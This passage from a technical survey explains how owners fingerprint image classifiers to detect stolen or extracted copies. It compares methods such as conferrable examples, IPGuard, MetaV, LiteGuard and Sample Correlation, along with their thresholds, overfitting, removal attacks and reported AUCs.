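An "independent" threshold is the highest matching rate found among independent models. It is usually low, so most surrogates exceed it, but another independent model may too. An "extracted" threshold is the lowest matching rate found among surrogates. Independent models are less likely to exceed it, but a thief can avoid detection by lowering a surrogate's matching rate only slightly. A "mixed" threshold is the average matching rate over both kinds of model.

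Suppose the owner has ten spare models, five independent and five surrogates. The independent models match between 20 and 45 of the 100 images, with an average of 30, and the surrogates match between 78 and 95, with an average of 88. The independent threshold is then 45%, the mixed threshold 59% and the extracted threshold 78%. The suspect with 82 matches exceeds all three thresholds, while the suspect with 60 exceeds only the independent and mixed ones.

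Liu and colleagues consider the mixed threshold the most sensible for realistic use. They also want whoever judges the dispute to fix one threshold for all claims before receiving any, which would stop an owner from choosing the threshold after seeing the suspect's result.

The spare models must not come from the 36 that the owner used to make the fingerprint. If the filter used labels, the 18 surrogates among those 36 match every image and the 18 reference models match none. Any threshold would separate the two groups perfectly, so they can't help the owner choose one.

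### Whether the mistakes carry over to unseen models

The suspect is never one of the 36 models, so the method assumes that a thief's surrogate will make the mistakes common to the owner's surrogates, and that other companies' models, like the owner's reference models, will not.

The search adjusts each image to suit these particular 36 models, and the filter then discards the failures, so some images will pass because of peculiarities that no other models share. This is called overfitting. It makes agreement among all 18 surrogates weaker evidence than it would be for an image picked in advance. If all 18 gave the wrong label for such an image, the owner could be 95% confident that at least about 85% of surrogates trained in the same way would also give it.

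Lukas and colleagues found that scores were nearly perfect on the owner's own models but fell to 0.49 on models that had played no part in the search. Dropout and the 0.95 filter evidently do not prevent overfitting, although 0.49 is still far above IPGuard's 0.15 in the table.

A score of 0.49 is possible whether or not the 75% threshold will work. If 70% of unseen surrogates and 30% of unseen reference models give the wrong label, the score is 0.49 and a typical surrogate would escape. If the rates are 95% and 48%, the score is about the same, but the test would catch a typical surrogate and clear a typical reference model. An owner therefore has to measure the two matching rates separately, on models that the search did not use.

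Other methods that learn from the owner's models have the same difficulty. AnaFP uses two small pools of models to stand in for all possible copies and all possible independent models. *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection*, the AnaFP paper, states that the resulting error cannot be calculated theoretically, and relies on experiments instead. AnaFP's results levelled off once each pool had more than about six models. The conferrable method may need more, because it adjusts every pixel in response to the models, which leaves more room for overfitting than using them to estimate a few quantities for each image, as AnaFP does.

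Variety among the models also matters. When AnaFP's pools held only fine-tuned copies and independent models with the source model's architecture, its AUC was 0.912. In the main experiment, whose pools included distilled copies and independent models of two architectures, it was 0.957. An owner who doesn't know which architecture a thief will choose has reason to train surrogates with several.

### The cost of training 36 models

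Lukas and colleagues call the training a one-time effort. The owner can use the finished fingerprint on any number of suspects, and testing each one takes only one query per image. The reference models don't depend on the source model, so the owner could also reuse them for a new version of it, provided the task stays the same. The owner would have to retrain the surrogates, because a new version makes different mistakes.

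Whether this is practical for the owner depends on how long the model takes to train. If each run takes an hour, a single machine can complete 36 runs in a day and a half. If each takes two weeks, the owner needs 72 weeks or many machines. Guan, Liang and He (2022), in *Are You Stealing My Model?*, criticise fingerprints based on adversarial examples for placing this burden on the owner. One version of their method needs far fewer surrogates than the conferrable method, and another needs none.

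Downloading suitable independent models would save half the training, but Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) point out in *LiteGuard* that public models are scarce in many fields. Training fewer models weakens the evidence. With six surrogates instead of 18, even an image picked in advance would have to fool all six before the owner could be 95% confident that it fools at least 61% of similar surrogates.

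Yang and colleagues measured how the number of trained models affects MetaV, an earlier method that trains its fingerprint inputs together with a network that evaluates the suspect model's responses. For models that predict molecular properties, MetaV's AUC was 0.598 with one trained model in each set and 0.849 with ten.

LiteGuard needs fewer training runs because it adds variety with checkpoints, which are snapshots of a model saved during training. Checkpoints from the middle of training worked best, because very early ones give almost random answers and very late ones are nearly identical to the finished model. LiteGuard also gives each fingerprint input its own small judging network, so there is less to overfit. With five trained models in each set and enough checkpoints to bring the total to ten, it reached an AUC of 0.944 on the molecule task, nearly matching MetaV with 30 trained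 models.

Checkpoints might also reduce the computation that the conferrable method needs, but they would have to be saved while training surrogates. Snapshots of the source model come from its own training run, so they can't be used to identify which mistakes a new network would learn from its answers. In Yang and colleagues' main experiments, LiteGuard trained on the source model, one independent model and the checkpoints of both. On CIFAR-100, its AUC was 0.996 for fine-tuned copies but only 0.786 for distilled ones.

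## How the conferrable fingerprint fared against removal and evasion

Lukas and colleagues reported in 2021 that their fingerprint separated surrogates from reference models perfectly on CIFAR-10, with an ROC AUC of 1.0. Their version of IPGuard scored 0.63. Most of their attempts to remove the fingerprint from stolen models failed, but adversarial training succeeded. Other researchers later measured lower AUCs even against plain extraction.

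### Agreement at small and large perturbations

How well the fingerprint works depends on ε, the limit on how far each pixel may change. At ε = 0.01, or two to three levels on the 0–255 scale, unseen surrogates gave the recorded wrong label on 85% of the images, and unseen reference models did so on 42%. At ε = 0.15, or about 38 levels, the surrogates did so on 98% and the reference models on 75%.

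Raising the limit therefore makes surrogates more consistent, but it raises the average for reference models more, so the gap narrows from 43 percentage points to 23. If the owner sets the threshold halfway between the two averages, it is 63.5% at the smaller limit, and a typical surrogate has to lose about 22 of its 85 matches on 100 images to escape detection. At the larger limit, the threshold is 86.5%, and losing 12 matches is enough.

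The owner also needs a separate threshold for each limit, because the 75% threshold that Lukas and colleagues chose for a limit of 0.025 would flag roughly half of all reference models at a limit of 0.15.

The rates at the smaller limit explain the conferrability score of 0.49 on unseen models, since 0.85 × (1 − 0.42) = 0.49. The surrogates repeat the source model's mistakes fairly reliably, but the reference models also make many of them, which accounts for most of the shortfall from a perfect score.

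### Why reference models agree so often

An agreement rate of 42% is well above chance. CIFAR-10 has nine wrong labels for each image, so a reference model that output one of them at random would match the recorded label only 11% of the time.

Lukas and colleagues found the explanation in the models' confusion matrices, which count how often a model mistakes each class for each of the others. Independent models confuse similar classes in the same direction. A model that misclassifies a cat is much more likely to label it "dog" than "ship". If the owner alters a cat image so that it is no longer classified as a cat, reference models will therefore often label it "dog" too.

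A larger limit probably makes this worse, because it leaves room to add real dog features. IPGuard avoids the natural confusions by aiming for the least likely label, but getting a model to label a cat as a ship usually takes a bigger change to the image than getting it to label the cat as a dog.

### Attempts to remove the fingerprint

A thief gains little from removing a fingerprint if doing so makes the model useless, so Lukas and colleagues required a surrogate to keep a test accuracy of at least 85.55%.

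Fine-tuning did not remove the fingerprint, and neither did pruning within that accuracy limit. Copies that had lost 90% of their weights fell below the limit. These results are unsurprising, since IPGuard also survives such changes. The fingerprint also persisted through retraining, which was the more important test, even when the new network had a different architecture.

The fingerprint also withstood three extraction attacks from earlier papers. The surrogate from one of these, Knockoff Nets, missed the accuracy requirement, so that result is weak evidence of how the fingerprint would fare against an accurate copy made the same way.

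Lukas and colleagues then dropped their assumption that the thief has few true labels. They mixed true labels into the surrogate's training data, and the fingerprint survived until more than half of the labels were true. A surrogate trained by a thief with a modest set of labelled data would therefore still inherit enough of the source model's mistakes for the test to work.

Transfer learning, which takes a network trained on one dataset and continues training it on another, removed the fingerprint when the attacker had the owner's data, CIFAR-10, but not when the attacker lacked it. The method was not designed for attackers who have the owner's data, although anyone can get a public dataset like CIFAR-10.

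Adversarial training damaged the fingerprint most. The stolen model's agreement fell to 15%, well below the 42% that reference models averaged at the smallest limit, so it looked less like a copy than they did. The fingerprint consists of adversarial examples, which adversarial training teaches a model to label correctly. The owner can't treat an unusually low matching rate as suspicious, because an independent model trained this way for security would presumably have a low rate too.

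Lukas and colleagues used true labels for the adversarial training attack, but their assumed thief has few of these. Guan and colleagues showed that labels from the source model are enough. On CIFAR-10, the conferrable fingerprint had an AUC of 0.52 against surrogates trained this way, hardly better than guessing. These surrogates were 77.1% to 83.6% accurate, depending on the architecture, which was only 2.5 to 3.8 percentage points below surrogates of the same architectures without adversarial training.

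### What an AUC of 1.0 shows with so few models

Lukas and colleagues calculated their AUC of 1.0 from at most ten unseen surrogates and ten unseen reference models. Ten of each make a hundred pairs to rank, but because the pairs reuse the same 20 models, they provide much less evidence than a hundred independent comparisons.

The test cleared all ten reference models, but with only ten models, the false positive rate could still be as high as about 26% at 95% confidence, as with IPGuard's ten independent models on ImageNet. The same bound applies to the share of surrogates that the test misses. In the earlier example of 1,000 suspects, 10 of them surrogates, a 26% false positive rate would mean that fewer than 4% of the accusations were correct, even if the test caught every surrogate.

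The true rate may be far lower, because 26% is the worst case the count allows. The gap between 85% and 42% also suggests that an innocent model would have to be unusual to pass for a surrogate. How unusual depends on how much independent models vary, and ten models from one laboratory provide little evidence about the extremes. A competitor's model may also differ from them in training data, architecture and training method.

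At the smallest limit, a threshold of 40% would flag about half of the unseen reference models. The same threshold would look very safe on the owner's own models, because their near-perfect conferrability scores mean that the 18 reference models used in the search almost never give the recorded label. The score of 0.49 comes from only five unseen models of each kind, so the averages for unseen models are approximate.

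Later researchers have been more cautious about what a match proves. Yang and colleagues, who developed LiteGuard, describe fingerprinting as an initial screening tool and recommend following up a positive result with more queries, other evidence or a formal decision by a third party.

### A re-test with four architectures

Guan and colleagues tested the conferrable fingerprint on a wider range of suspects while developing a competing method. They split the training images equally between the owner and the attacker. To test extraction, they trained five surrogates in each of four architectures and compared them with independent models in the same architectures. The table gives the AUCs for the conferrable fingerprint.

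| Attack | CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pruning | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Extraction from labels | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Extraction from probabilities | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Extraction with adversarial training | 0.52 | 0.78 |

Against extraction from labels on CIFAR-10, the conferrable fingerprint scored barely higher than IPGuard. Its lead was clearer against extraction from probabilities. IPGuard scored 0.81 in both cases.

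Guan and colleagues observed that matching rates varied widely between architectures. Some networks are harder to fool than others, so a surrogate with a robust architecture can match fewer images than an independent model with a fragile one. When that happens, no single threshold can separate surrogates from independent models. Lukas and colleagues had also retrained surrogates with different architectures, but their perfect AUC evidently did not carry over to Guan and colleagues' mixture of models.

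The results were better on Tiny-ImageNet, where Guan and colleagues used 100 classes. With 99 possible wrong labels, independent models may be less likely to give the same one, although IPGuard also did well there, at 0.97 for both kinds of extraction. In an appendix, Lukas and colleagues also reported experiments with more than ten classes, using ImageNet32, a version of ImageNet with 32-by-32-pixel images.

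The conferrable test can't be used if the thief adapts the stolen model to a new set of classes, because the recorded labels are no longer among the model's possible outputs. It is also slow to set up. In Guan and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, making the fingerprint took about seven hours, compared with less than eight minutes for IPGuard.

### Suspects that recognise the test

The operator of a stolen model doesn't need to remove the fingerprint if they can recognize the owner's queries and answer them differently. Lukas and colleagues tested this risk with a detector trained on adversarial examples from other attacks. The detector had an AUC of 0.67 on fingerprint images with small perturbations.

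This detector is weak, but it may be good enough. Suppose a surrogate matches 90 of 100 images and the threshold is 75%. The operator only has to spoil 16 of the matching answers, about 18%, to fall below the threshold. If the detector's scores for each kind of image follow a bell curve of the same width, an AUC of 0.67 is enough to do that while disturbing about 6% of ordinary customers' queries. Whether the operator would accept that depends on the service, but an owner would be unwise to rely on a margin of 15 matches.

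The detector's training data also included no conferrable examples. An operator who knew the method could make some and train a better detector on them, but would first have to train a collection of surrogates and reference models.

Evidence from a related problem suggests that knowing the method helps an attacker a great deal. In *The Fingerprinting Paradox*, Hoque, Riya and colleagues (2026) studied integrity checks, in which an owner gives a model to a hosting company and later queries it to check whether the company has altered it. The owner looks for inputs whose labels change after slight tampering, whereas an ownership fingerprint needs labels that survive modification. A dishonest host can keep a copy of the original model and use it to answer any query that looks like a check.

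Hoque and colleagues proved that sensitive queries are always recognisable to some extent. Let s(x) be the probability that tampering changes the label of input x, and let Δ be the average of s over the owner's check queries minus its average over genuine inputs. Then

best possible balanced accuracy ≥ (1 + |Δ|)/2

where balanced accuracy is the average of two rates, the share of check queries that a detector catches and the share of genuine inputs that it lets through. Guessing gives 0.5.

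If check queries and genuine inputs followed the same distribution, any property of the inputs would have the same average in both. Sensitivity is such a property and always lies between 0 and 1, so the distance between the two distributions is at least the difference between its averages. That distance determines how well the best detector can tell check queries from genuine inputs.

For the five integrity checks tested, estimates of Δ ranged from 0.059 to 0.423, which guarantees a balanced accuracy of only 53% to 71%. Real detectors did much better, with an average AUC of at least 0.989 for every method when the host knew which one the owner used. The check with the smallest Δ was among the easiest to detect, so Hoque and colleagues concluded that much of the signal comes from traces left by how the queries are made rather than from sensitivity itself.

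Detection was less reliable when the host's training data left out the owner's method. On average, detectors still caught at least 98% of the queries from three of the methods, but only 54% and 66% from the other two. Keeping the method secret therefore gives some protection, but only for some methods.

Once the host filtered out the queries it recognised, the sensitive checks lost their advantage over ordinary images, which are far less sensitive but rarely arouse suspicion. To be 95% sure of seeing ten changed labels, an owner needed 2,589 queries with the least affected method and 221 with ordinary images. Hoque and colleagues then designed queries that were harder to recognise, but these were hardly more sensitive than ordinary images.

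The theorem is about tampering, and the experiments did not include ownership fingerprints. But its proof would also work for other properties that range from 0 to 1, such as the share of reference models that disagree with the source model's label. This share is 58% for conferrable images at the smallest limit. If it is 15% for ordinary photographs, the difference is 0.43, and some detector must be able to tell the two kinds of image apart with a balanced accuracy of at least 71.5%.

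A thief may be unable to build that detector, since it could require reference models the thief doesn't have. But by this argument, no fingerprint can be statistically identical to ordinary traffic if independent models answer it differently from the source model.

### Overfitting to the owner's models in MetaV and LiteGuard

Some later methods train both the inputs and the rule for judging suspects, which leaves even more room to overfit than in the conferrable method.

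Pan, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *MetaV*, replaced label matching with a small network called a meta-verifier. It reads a suspect's outputs on 100 inputs and returns p₊, the probability that the suspect is stolen. The owner trains the inputs and the verifier together to maximise

log p₊(M) + mean of log p₊(C) + mean of log(1 − p₊(R))

where M is the source model, the first mean runs over stolen copies C, and the second runs over independent models R. At each of 1,000 steps, the owner draws one copy and one independent model at random, runs them and the source model on the inputs, and adjusts both the inputs and the verifier.

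This formula doesn't refer to classes or boundaries, so an owner can also use it to protect models that predict numbers or generate images. Pan and colleagues tried it on a model that calculates doses of the drug warfarin and another that generates pictures of clothing.

The main comparison of MetaV with other fingerprinting methods used a classifier of skin lesions. The researchers made 70 stolen and 70 independent models, trained MetaV on a random half of them and tested it on the other half. MetaV classified all 70 test models correctly. It scored 0.86 on Cao and colleagues' measure, which rewards a wide gap between the two groups. IPGuard came second with about 0.27, so the conferrable fingerprint scored no higher than 0.27 or so.

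Of the 70 stolen models in the comparison, 48 were pruned copies, some with 15 of every 16 filters missing, and only 14 were distilled, so it was mainly a test of pruning rather than extraction. Cao and colleagues had stopped pruning once accuracy fell by more than three percentage points, which may be one reason IPGuard did so much better in their experiments. MetaV's test models were made with the same procedures as its training models, with different random choices, so its perfect result doesn't show how it would classify an unfamiliar kind of suspect.

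For CIFAR-100, MetaV's 100 input images contain about 307,000 pixel values, and its verifier has about a million weights. The owner fits all 1.3 million numbers together, possibly to only a handful of models. LiteGuard pairs each image with a separate verifier that has one weight for each of the 100 classes, so each pair has only 3,172 numbers to fit.

Yang and colleagues compared MetaV and LiteGuard on 91 stolen and 100 independent models that neither method had seen in training. With one trained model on each side, MetaV reached an AUC of 0.676 on CIFAR-100 and LiteGuard reached 0.936. Each of LiteGuard's two changes to MetaV raised the AUC on its own, to 0.809 with the extra training checkpoints and to 0.793 with separate verifiers instead of a shared one.

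A further experiment varied how many images shared a verifier. The AUC fell steadily from 0.936 when each image had its own verifier to 0.906 with groups of ten and 0.853 with groups of 50. Adding more images helped LiteGuard but eventually harmed MetaV, as one would expect if MetaV was overfitting.

Yang and colleagues tested only one form of extraction, distillation, in which the student learns from the source model's full outputs. They did not try surrogates trained on labels alone or attacks that choose their queries. LiteGuard did worst against distillation on three of the five tasks. Its AUC against distilled copies was 0.786 on CIFAR-100, 0.645 for molecular properties and 0.534 for protein properties. On the other two tasks, generating housing records and weather sequences, it was 0.991.

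LiteGuard's training models included no distilled students, and reducing overfitting doesn't make up for that. On CIFAR-100, ADV-TRA, which follows a series of adversarial examples across the decision boundary, did slightly better against distilled copies, with an AUC of 0.816.

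## Shared mistakes on ordinary inputs

An owner can find inputs that the source model gets wrong among ordinary, unaltered images. The CIFAR-10 model that Guan and colleagues fingerprinted was 87.3% accurate, so it misclassified about one photograph in eight. A surrogate trained on that model's outputs inherits many of these mistakes, as it does the ones behind conferrable examples. Because the photographs are unaltered, they contain no traces of a search procedure that the suspect's operator could detect. Adversarial training, which defeated the conferrable fingerprint, does little to correct these mistakes because it trains a model to resist small alterations, and these photographs have none.

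### How Sample Correlation compares two models

Sample Correlation, a 2022 method by Guan and colleagues, compares which inputs produce similar outputs in each model, rather than checking the suspect model's outputs one at a time. If the source model gives two photographs similar outputs, a stolen copy probably will too.

The owner distils several surrogates from the source model, then searches their own data for photographs that the source and all the surrogates get wrong, even if their wrong labels differ. The owner can also train reference models on the true labels and keep only the photographs that the reference models get right, which makes the remaining mistakes more specific to copies.

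The owner sends the n chosen photographs to both models. Each output oᵢ is a list of class probabilities, and the owner computes the similarity of every pair:

Cᵢⱼ = (oᵢ · oⱼ) / (‖oᵢ‖ ‖oⱼ‖)

This cosine similarity is 1 if the model spreads its confidence over the classes in the same way for both photographs, and close to 0 if it favours different classes. The similarities fill an n-by-n matrix for each model, and the distance between the models is the average difference between matching entries:

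distance = (1/n²) · Σ |Cᵢⱼ(suspect) − Cᵢⱼ(source)|

A suspect model counts as stolen if its distance is at or below a threshold d. If its API returns only labels, the owner turns each label into a list of probabilities by giving the labeled class most of the probability and spreading the rest evenly across the other classes.

Suppose the source model labels two photographs "dog" and a third "ship". When only labels are available, the similarity of two photographs is 1 if they share a label and nearly 0 if they don't. If a suspect labels all three "dog", the third photograph's similarity to each of the others rises from nearly 0 to 1. Each pair appears twice in the matrix, so four of the nine entries change and the distance is about 0.44. If another suspect labels the first two "truck" and the third "plane", its distance from the source is zero, although none of its labels match the source's.

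Sample Correlation can still work after a thief adapts the model to new classes, because it doesn't depend on the names of the labels. A test based on recorded labels can't be used in that case. Guan and colleagues adapted a CIFAR-10 model to ten classes from CIFAR-100, and their test had an AUC of 1.0 when the suspect returned probabilities. When the suspect returned only labels, the AUC was 0.9 if the thief had retrained only the last layer, but 0.0 if the thief had retrained the whole network. An AUC of 0.0 means that every stolen model looked less like the source than every independent model.

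Ignoring the label names also discards evidence. If the source model labels two cats "dog" and a reference model correctly labels both "cat", the pair has the same similarity in both models' matrices, so comparing the matrices doesn't reveal the source model's mistake.

### Accuracy, cost and the choice of threshold

On CIFAR-10, Sample Correlation had an AUC of 1.0 against every attack that Guan and colleagues tried, including extraction from labels and extraction followed by adversarial training. The conferrable fingerprint scored well below that against those two attacks. On Tiny-ImageNet, adversarial training lowered Sample Correlation's AUC to 0.92.

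Fifty misclassified photographs were enough for the test, but the owner usually needed thousands of ordinary photographs to find them. When the owner had only 100 photographs and used the ones the source model got wrong, the AUC for detecting copies extracted from labels was 0.88, no better than using all 100. At 87.3% accuracy, the source model would misclassify only about 13 of the 100.

Guan and colleagues therefore developed a version that pastes patches of one photograph onto another and flips the result. These composites are hard enough that independent models disagree about them, so the owner doesn't need many photographs or any surrogates. Preparing this fingerprint took 4.45 seconds, compared with 40 minutes for the original version, but its AUC against adversarially trained surrogates on CIFAR-10 was 0.92 instead of 1.0.

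In *Sample Correlation for Fingerprinting Deep Face Recognition*, Guan, Liang and colleagues (2024) compared 14 ways of degrading photographs and got the best results from JPEG compression, which any website might apply to an image. With compressed photographs, the AUC was 1.0 on CIFAR-10, even after adversarial training, and 0.92 on identifying emotions from faces, for surrogates trained on labels.

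They also tried an "independent" threshold, set at the smallest distance between the source model and any of four independent models. This is risky with so few models, because a fifth independent model from the same population has a one-in-five chance of being the closest to the source, and the test would then wrongly flag it as a copy.

On the emotion task, the AUC for fine-tuned copies was 1.0, but the F1 score, which also penalises false alarms at the chosen threshold, was 0.95. With all 20 copies caught, that score corresponds to about two false alarms among the 20 independent models.

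### Choosing inputs of the right difficulty

Misclassified inputs are useful because models differ on them, but an input can also be too hard to help. Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022) reasoned in *FBI* that every model gives the same answer to an easy photograph, while answers to a very hard one are close to random, even from a modified copy of the source model. They tested different mixtures of easy and hard photographs on 35 ImageNet classifiers and 1,046 modified versions of them.

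In its simplest form, their test records only whether each model's label is right or wrong. It then measures how much the source's results Y reveal about the suspect's results Z:

D = 1 − I(Y, Z) / min(H(Y), H(Z))

I is the mutual information between the two models' results, which is zero if they are unrelated. H is the entropy, which measures how varied a set of results is. D is 0 if the models are right and wrong on the same photographs, and 1 if their results are statistically independent. The owner can't use only photographs that the source gets wrong, because the source's results would then have no variation to compare.

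With 100 queries and a false positive rate of 5%, random photographs detected 79.4% of modified copies. Choosing photographs so that the source model got 30% right and 70% wrong raised this to 91.1%. Maho and colleagues reached 95.2% with photographs on which a large collection of models disagreed most, but an owner would first have to assemble that collection. Their version of IPGuard, which uses altered images near the decision boundary, detected 66.9%.

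These figures cover copies that a thief has lightly modified, because Maho and colleagues assumed that the thief lacked the resources to train a new model. They also note that their method doesn't work on nearly perfect classifiers, because they make too few mistakes.

### A simpler test and its guarantee

In *Queries, Representation & Detection*, Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) asked how elaborate a fingerprinting method an owner needs. They proposed a baseline that picks a random input the source model gets wrong, sends it to the suspect model, and flags the suspect if it gives the same wrong answer. They called it the Anna Karenina Heuristic, after Tolstoy's line that happy families are all alike while each unhappy family is unhappy in its own way.

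The baseline never misses an exact copy, which must repeat the mistake. For any other suspect, Godinot and colleagues proved that

P(cleared) ≥ (δ − (1 − α′)) / (1 − α)

where α is the source model's accuracy, α′ is the suspect's accuracy, and δ is the share of all inputs on which the two models disagree. If both are 90% accurate and they disagree on 15% of inputs, the bound is (0.15 − 0.10) / 0.10 = 0.5. One query therefore clears an independent model at least half the time. A random input would clear it only when the models disagree on that input, which happens 15% of the time.

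Out of 1,000 inputs, the source and the suspect each get 100 wrong, and they disagree on 150. When they disagree and the source is right, the suspect is wrong, which can happen on at most 100 inputs. So at least 50 of the disagreements are on inputs the source gets wrong.

The bound weakens quickly as the models become more alike. For two 90% accurate models, it is 0.2 if they disagree on 12% of inputs and zero if they disagree on 10%. The actual chance of clearing an independent model may be higher, but the theorem no longer gives a useful guarantee.

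It also treats every suspect that isn't identical to the source as innocent. A surrogate that is 90% accurate and disagrees with the source on 15% of inputs has the same minimum chance of being cleared as an independent model with the same accuracy and disagreement rate. Whether the test can detect surrogates therefore depends on how often they repeat the source's mistakes in practice.

### From one query to many

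A single query with a 50% chance of a false alarm is weak evidence, so the owner has to send more. To detect an exact copy, the best rule is to require a match on every query, because the copy always passes. If the queries are ten of the source's mistakes chosen at random, an independent model that repeats half of the source's mistakes passes with probability 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand.

Surrogates are imperfect copies, so this rule misses most of them. A surrogate that repeats 80% of the source's mistakes has a 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, chance of repeating all ten in a ten-query test, and almost no chance of repeating all 100 in a 100-query test. Adding queries makes the rule less likely to implicate an innocent company but more likely to miss a stolen copy.

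The owner should instead count matches and set a threshold between the counts expected from a surrogate and from an independent model. Over 100 queries, the surrogate averages 80 matches and the independent model 50. A threshold of 65 catches almost every such surrogate and wrongly flags the independent model about 0.2% of the time.

Godinot and colleagues suggest a majority vote over repeated queries, which amounts to a threshold of 50%. In this example, the vote would wrongly identify the independent model as a copy about half the time, however many queries the owner sent.

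The threshold of 65 looks safe only because the example gives every independent model the same match rate. Real match rates vary, and more queries only make the estimate of each suspect's rate more precise. That may be why most of the schemes Godinot and colleagues tested stopped improving after 50 to 100 queries. Sample Correlation got worse between 100 and 400. The researchers believe that the similarities within each matrix rise as it grows, for both stolen and independent models, and that this narrows the gap between them.

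### Queries, representation and detection

To find out what makes a fingerprint work, Godinot and colleagues divided existing methods into three components. The query component chooses the inputs. The representation puts a model's outputs into a form that can be compared, such as a list of labels or Sample Correlation's matrix. Detection compares the two models' representations to decide whether one is a copy of the other, using either a distance and a threshold or a trained classifier.

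One survey groups the conferrable fingerprint and IPGuard with the many methods that use adversarial queries. Sample Correlation and the test by Maho and colleagues use the source model's mistakes on ordinary inputs. MetaV trains its queries and its detector together.

Godinot and colleagues recombined the separable parts of four existing methods into about 100 new ones, many of which performed worse than the originals. But when they kept IPGuard's procedure and started it from images that the source model already got wrong, its true positive rate rose by ten percentage points on one set of tests. They conclude in their conference poster for *Queries, Representation & Detection* that choosing misclassified inputs helps greatly and that the representation matters little.

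Geng and colleagues later described the Anna Karenina Heuristic as a method that makes adversarial examples from misclassified images. That description fits the modified IPGuard better than the baseline, which does not alter its images.

### Six schemes compared at 100 queries

Godinot and colleagues compared their baseline with random inputs and four published methods: IPGuard, Sample Correlation, ModelDiff and Zest of LIME. ModelDiff measures how much a model's output changes between an image and an adversarial version of it. Zest of LIME queries the model with many variants of each image, built from small regions of it.

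The table shows the share of stolen models that each of six schemes detected with 100 queries, at a threshold where the scheme wrongly flagged at most 5% of independent models. It does not include the conferrable fingerprint.

| Scheme | Exact copy | Fine-tuned | Pruned | Trained on probabilities | Trained on labels | Trained on labels, then adversarially |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPGuard | 100% | 100% | 94% | 64% | 12% | 2% |
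| ModelDiff | 100% | 100% | 94% | 59% | 14% | 16% |
| Random inputs | 100% | 100% | 71% | 46% | 7% | 6% |
| Zest of LIME | 100% | 100% | 86% | 74% | 38% | 29% |
| Sample Correlation | 100% | 100% | 92% | 81% | 59% | 100% |
| Shared-mistake baseline | 100% | 100% | 91% | 78% | 46% | 92% |

Even random inputs catch every exact and fine-tuned copy, so catching those copies is weak evidence that a method is good. The schemes differ most on surrogates trained on labels alone. There, random inputs are barely better than flagging 5% of models at random, and IPGuard catches only 12%. Sample Correlation catches 59% and the baseline 46%, but the baseline needs only labels from the suspect, without surrogates or a similarity matrix.

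Neither is good enough for searching the market. In the earlier example, where 10 of 1,000 suspects are surrogates, fewer than one in ten of the models the baseline flags would be surrogates.

In the last column, the thief has also used adversarial training. IPGuard falls to 2%, below the rate at which it may flag innocent models, while Sample Correlation reaches 100% and the baseline 92%. Adversarial training evidently removes adversarial fingerprints but leaves natural mistakes in place. This is plausible because, in Guan and colleagues' version of the attack, the thief still trains on the source model's labels, including the wrong ones.

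### Why the benchmarks may flatter some methods

The figures in the last two columns come from different sets of models, so they don't show that adversarial training makes a surrogate easier to catch. Godinot and colleagues used the ModelReuse benchmark, with photographs of flowers and dogs, and SACBench, the CIFAR-10 models from the original Sample Correlation experiments. Both contain surrogates trained on labels, but only SACBench, the easier benchmark for tests based on mistakes, contains adversarially trained ones.

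Godinot and colleagues traced this to how often each suspect disagreed with the source model on the source's mistakes. In SACBench, stolen models disagreed much less often than independent ones, and the rates varied little within each group. In ModelReuse, the two groups' rates overlapped substantially. Some independent models repeated more of the source's mistakes than some stolen models did, so no threshold on the number of matches could completely separate the two groups.

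SACBench is therefore especially well suited to Sample Correlation, the method its creators proposed. It also suits the baseline, which counts the mistakes that separate SACBench's two groups. Godinot and colleagues suspect that SACBench's models are too uniform. A provider whose competitors use unfamiliar data and training methods should expect results closer to those on ModelReuse.

The limit of 100 queries also favours some methods over others. Zest of LIME normally uses between 1,000 and 128,000, so the table probably understates how well it could perform with more. However, sending many queries makes the test more conspicuous and may disrupt the suspect's service.

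Many tasks in the benchmarks are also easy, so a method that catches every exact, fine-tuned and compressed copy can have a high average score while missing most surrogates trained on labels. The poster for *Queries, Representation & Detection* calls for harder benchmarks. It also describes the false positive rate as "intractable", because an owner can easily make more stolen copies to test but can't sample all the models that other people might train.

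### When independent models make the same mistakes

A suspect repeats a mistake only if it gets the same input wrong and gives the same wrong answer. Independent models do both more often than they would by chance. *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (2023) found that image classifiers made similar judgements even when their underlying networks or training labels differed.

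Yes-or-no tasks are an extreme case because each question has only one possible wrong answer. In the 2024 experiments, Guan and colleagues tested a system that decides whether two photographs show the same person. Matching individual mistakes gave an average AUC of 0.44, worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Sample Correlation scored 0.98 when the researchers compared each face with 50 reference photographs and treated the 50 yes-or-no answers as the model's output for that face.

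Language models share mistakes too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time in one collection of 349 models and 60% in another of 71. These rates were about double the baseline or more. More accurate models agreed more, which makes shared mistakes weaker evidence for a provider whose most likely suspects are its strongest competitors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, often because that option was attractive.

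*Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* (2024) compares such models to students who keep choosing the same wrong answers in an exam, perhaps because they share a misunderstanding. It corrects for chance with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is how often the two models agree on inputs they both get wrong, and pₑ is how often they would agree by chance. If two models agree on 60% of their joint mistakes and chance would give 33%, κ is 0.4. But a single figure for chance treats an obvious trap and an obscure error alike. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) instead sets a baseline for each question, based on how strongly its wrong answers attract other models.

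An owner could weight mistakes in the same way. Suppose 80% of surrogates repeat a particular mistake. A match is then only 1.3 times as likely from a surrogate as from an independent model if 60% of reference models also make the mistake, but 80 times as likely if 1% do. But estimating a rate as low as 1% takes hundreds of reference models, and the estimate holds only if the suspect resembles them.

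## Traces of the owner's training data

A model usually behaves a little differently on its training examples than on new ones, and the owner of a private training set may be the only person who knows which examples those are. Maini, Yaghini and Papernot (2021) used this to test for stolen models in *Dataset Inference*. They reasoned that a thief wants what the source model learned from its data, so any useful copy should carry some information about that data, whether the thief took the weights, took the data or bought answers through the API.

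It is less obvious that a surrogate carries traces of the owner's training data, since it may never have seen any of the owner's training images. *Students Parrot Their Teachers* (2023) gives some evidence that it can. It describes an attack that used only a student's answers on ten other images to predict, with 73% accuracy, whether the teacher had trained on a particular picture of a parrot.

### Why the owner needs many examples

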